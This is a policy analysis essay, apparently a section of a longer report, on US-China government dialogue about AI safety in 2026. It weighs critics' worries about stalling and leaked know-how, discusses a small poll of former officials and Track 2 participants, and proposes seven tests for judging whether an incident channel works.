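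Wang Zichen, a Beijing analyst quoted by ABC News, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last. That would matter most when leaders change. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and officials who already know their counterparts could keep working together after that.

American politicians of both parties have made the case more cautiously. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department official, told Semafor in May that the two most powerful countries need "some baseline relationship", though he wanted to see the details. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks as a route to "some kind of international agreement". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on their experience of seven years of unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security to argue for sustained dialogue despite the rivalry.

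The obvious objection to Wang's argument is that the 2024 dialogue was a working-level contact and ended after one meeting. Wang also described an effort to make stability last, but did not say the effort would work. The claim that nothing bigger was possible is hard to test, because Trump was one of the two people who decided what was possible. In Lima in 2024, the two governments did agree on more than contact. Supporters can also cite Lima, since AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the Lima statement, though that link is unproven.

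### Talking instead of acting

Kimmel writes that both governments might want to "talk but do nothing" because they need a deliverable for a summit that has produced little else, want to look like responsible powers, or hope to stall binding rules. The need for deliverables was plain in October 2026, when officials were discussing whether cooperation on AI could be one in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The dialogue from the previous summit still had not held its next session.

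After Shenzhen, Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan told Reuters that the year's three summits had achieved Xi's goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, described much the same thing with approval, saying he expected the next summit to bring stability without much progress, "and that's enough".

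Kuo and Shen were talking about the summits in general, not about AI, but China's trade record in 2026 gives their remarks some support. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. Shen said Beijing has learned to keep its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington turns tougher. If Beijing treats the incident channel the same way, it might name a contact at one summit and agree on a message form at the next, and both governments could announce each step as a new result.

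Asia Society makes a version of this criticism that doesn't assume bad faith. Leaders may sincerely want cooperation, but their endorsement gives "a channel rather than a process" if no agency at home can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of such an agency for the end of the Geneva talks. Diplomats and White House generalists ran those talks, which did not survive the change of administration. An agency that needed the results for its own work might have kept asking for a second meeting. This explanation is plausible, although chip controls and an election were also obstacles. Asia Society still wants the new dialogue to go ahead, partly because it hopes the talks will push both governments to build the institutions they lack. It expects this to take at least a year or two.

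In Congress, the people who want binding limits on AI have mostly asked for more talks. The 17 senators said they supported the dialogue and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). A group of House Democrats had urged AI diplomacy with China a week earlier, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to cover the pace of AI development. These groups see the dialogue as the place to negotiate limits. The charge that it is a stalling tactic comes more from people who distrust Beijing.

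A channel is a substitute only if it displaces something. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails anyway, so it is hard to name a binding agreement that the dialogue displaced. The dialogue could do more damage indirectly, if legislators in Washington or ministers in other countries felt less need to act because the two governments seemed to be dealing with the matter, but so far this is speculation.

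Beijing has also publicly asked for more than alerts. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang was still proposing only discussion, though, and Beijing risks little by proposing rules that Trump is certain to refuse.

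### What talks might give away

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May that he would be "very wary" of a channel. He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Talks could give away intellectual property even if nobody stole a file. To explain why a safety test works, an American expert may have to describe the weaknesses it looks for and how a good model avoids them, which would be useful to a Chinese developer. American companies already worry about this. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

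Talks could also restrain one country more than the other. The critics Kimmel describes point to China's slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments. The usual example is the 2015 pledge on hacking. Vague wording increases the risk of uneven restraint. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which might mean that it protects its users or that it keeps foreign technology out of Chinese systems. If both governments agreed to that phrase but interpreted it differently, the one with the stricter interpretation would give up more.

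The third worry is that Washington will make concessions just to get meetings. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, called the Biden administration's attempts to restore contact "zombie engagement". He thought it was holding back measures against China to get meetings. That spring, Reuters had reported that the State Department delayed sanctions and export controls after the balloon incident to limit the damage to relations.

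The AI talks of 2026 show less sign of such a trade. Stanciuc reported that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed the alert system. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to AsiaOne. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters in the same article that China had won strategic space on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, and that the United States had gained nothing strategically. Wang was judging the summits as a whole, and even if that judgment is right, nobody has tied any of those gains to the incident channel.

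Kimmel would keep disputes such as export controls out of AI safety discussions and in the economic talks, where the governments already discuss them. This is sensible but awkward, because China's commerce ministry considers the AI dialogue part of those same economic talks, according to Global Times. The officials who might trade a chip rule for a safety promise will therefore be in the same talks.

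Some former American officials think information would flow the other way, with safety talks giving Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in the South China Morning Post in July. A Chinese official who read that article would presumably have taken it as a warning about such talks.

Chinese critics make their own version of the concession argument, that safety talks are a polite form of containment. Kimmel cites a recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If both countries paused AI development, the one ahead would stay ahead. Bessent calls the United States the undisputed leader in AI, and Trump says he wants to keep it there, so a Chinese official has some reason to ask whom a pause would help. A limit on releasing powerful models for public download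 would also fall heavily on Chinese companies, which publish many of the best downloadable models.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives the most careful statement of this suspicion in the survey by AI Safety in China. She says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She still wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, provided the exchange is on equal terms and poorer countries have a say in global rules.

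Blumenthal and the Chinese critics can't both be right about which country would gain an advantage, although both countries could lose something they value. Their fears still reinforce each other, because a government that suspects a trap will send vague messages, which will confirm the other government's suspicion that its counterpart came only to listen.

### Thirteen opinions

In Kimmel's poll, seven former American officials were gloomier about an AI dialogue than six people who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial (Track 2) talks about it. The former officials had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that a dialogue could make meaningful progress) and once for value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

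The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, although the Track 2 group thought the topics more urgent. They differed most on whether cooperation was feasible. The former officials gave it a better than even chance only on nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI that helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
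- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

Of the leading four topics, only nuclear risk is also on the former officials' short list. They gave the other three no better than an even chance, so those topics must be in the leading four because of their value or the Track 2 group's optimism. Software repair, which the former officials thought feasible, is not in the leading four, presumably because the raters thought it less important. The easiest topics to agree on were therefore mostly not the most important, as a critic who sees the dialogue as a substitute would expect.

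The poll can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Kimmel found both groups through personal connections, plus referrals for those who weren't former officials, so another diplomat with different connections might have got different answers. With seven raters, one person changing a score from 1 to 5 moves the average by more than half a point. If ratings within each group typically varied by about one point, the two groups' averages on a topic would have to differ by about 1.2 points, a large gap on a 1-to-5 scale, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

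The Track 2 group's optimism about nearly all the topics is weaker evidence than its consistency suggests, because the same six people produced all the ratings, and someone who is hopeful about one topic is likely to be hopeful about others. The topics also came partly from an existing list of promising ones, so weaker ideas had already dropped out. The leading topics overlap, since terrorists with biological weapons would fit three of the four. The group of former officials was entirely American, so it didn't include the other side, whose cooperation a dialogue would also need.

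The difference between the groups is still plausible. Former negotiators have watched Beijing cancel talks over unrelated disputes, while participants in Track 2 talks have found that Chinese scientists share many of their worries. An official dialogue will be more like the talks the former negotiators took part in.

### Seven tests

Supporters and critics could argue about intentions indefinitely, so they might find it easier to agree beforehand on what a working channel would do and then check whether this one does it.

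| Test | Who could check it | What failing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments name a counterpart | Anyone | A government has not decided who is responsible, or does not want to be reached |
| They agree on a written mandate | Anyone, if they publish it | They have a subject but no task |
| The second meeting happens on time | Anyone | Officials had more important things to do |
| The other side answers a test message | The two governments | The channel exists only on paper |
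| The channel stays open during an unrelated quarrel | Mostly anyone | It depends on good relations and may be missing when they are bad |
| A government sends a message it would rather not send | The two governments, unless the story leaks | Officials use the channel only when it suits them |
| Somebody acts differently because of a message | Often nobody, for certain | The channel has produced contact but no protection so far |

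A counterpart should be a named office with a deputy, and both governments should give reporters the same answer about who it is. If neither government has named one for the incident channel after a few more summits, Asia Society's diagnosis will look right, because naming an office is easy unless several ministries are competing for the role.

A written mandate should satisfy both the critics who fear a concession and those who want results. It can list what officials must produce and by when, and what they may not discuss, such as the inner workings of a company's model. Without one, Blumenthal has no way to know what limits the talks have. The governments might have good reasons to keep parts of the mandate secret, but they could at least confirm that it exists.

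In May Bessent said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China, but they took about 18 weeks to start. The session promised for November may also be late. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, but a gap of a year would put the new dialogue in the same position as the one in Geneva.

Answering a test message shows that somebody is at the desk and has permission to reply. The governments would probably keep the results to themselves, but American officials could share them privately with congressional committees, so a sceptical senator could check whether test messages were being answered. If only one side keeps failing to answer, the other at least learns that its counterpart is not taking the channel seriously.

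By November, commentators already disagreed about whether the US-China AI talks would survive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports of a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and American politicians were calling for tighter limits on technology exports to China. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the talks would survive. He quotes the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, who thought the scandal had extinguished the "already faint hopes" for them. The leaders met and discussed AI a week later, which supports MacCarthy's prediction. But no separate session on AI has been reported, so Thorbecke could still be right about the dialogue.

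Surviving a quarrel should count in a channel's favor only if neither government gave up much to keep talking. If the United States kept the channel open by dropping an export control, or China did so by staying silent about an arms sale to Taiwan, the channel would have survived, but the critics who see it as a concession would be right.

The most informative message would be one that embarrassed the sender, such as a warning that one of its own companies had lost control of a model. A cheerful report about a successful safety exercise would show very little. Outsiders may never see the embarrassing kind, so years of public silence would not prove that nobody had sent one. But if a serious incident became public and the responsible government admitted that it had told the other side nothing, the channel would have failed at its main job. (The near-boarding of the Chinese ship doesn't count,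 because it happened before there was a channel to use.)

A channel would change conduct if, for example, a Chinese cloud company shut down servers after an American alert, or an American laboratory repaired a flaw that Chinese testers had found. It could go years without producing either simply because nothing had gone wrong, so supporters can reasonably ask for patience on changes in conduct, but not on the counterpart, the mandate or the second meeting, which don't depend on an accident.
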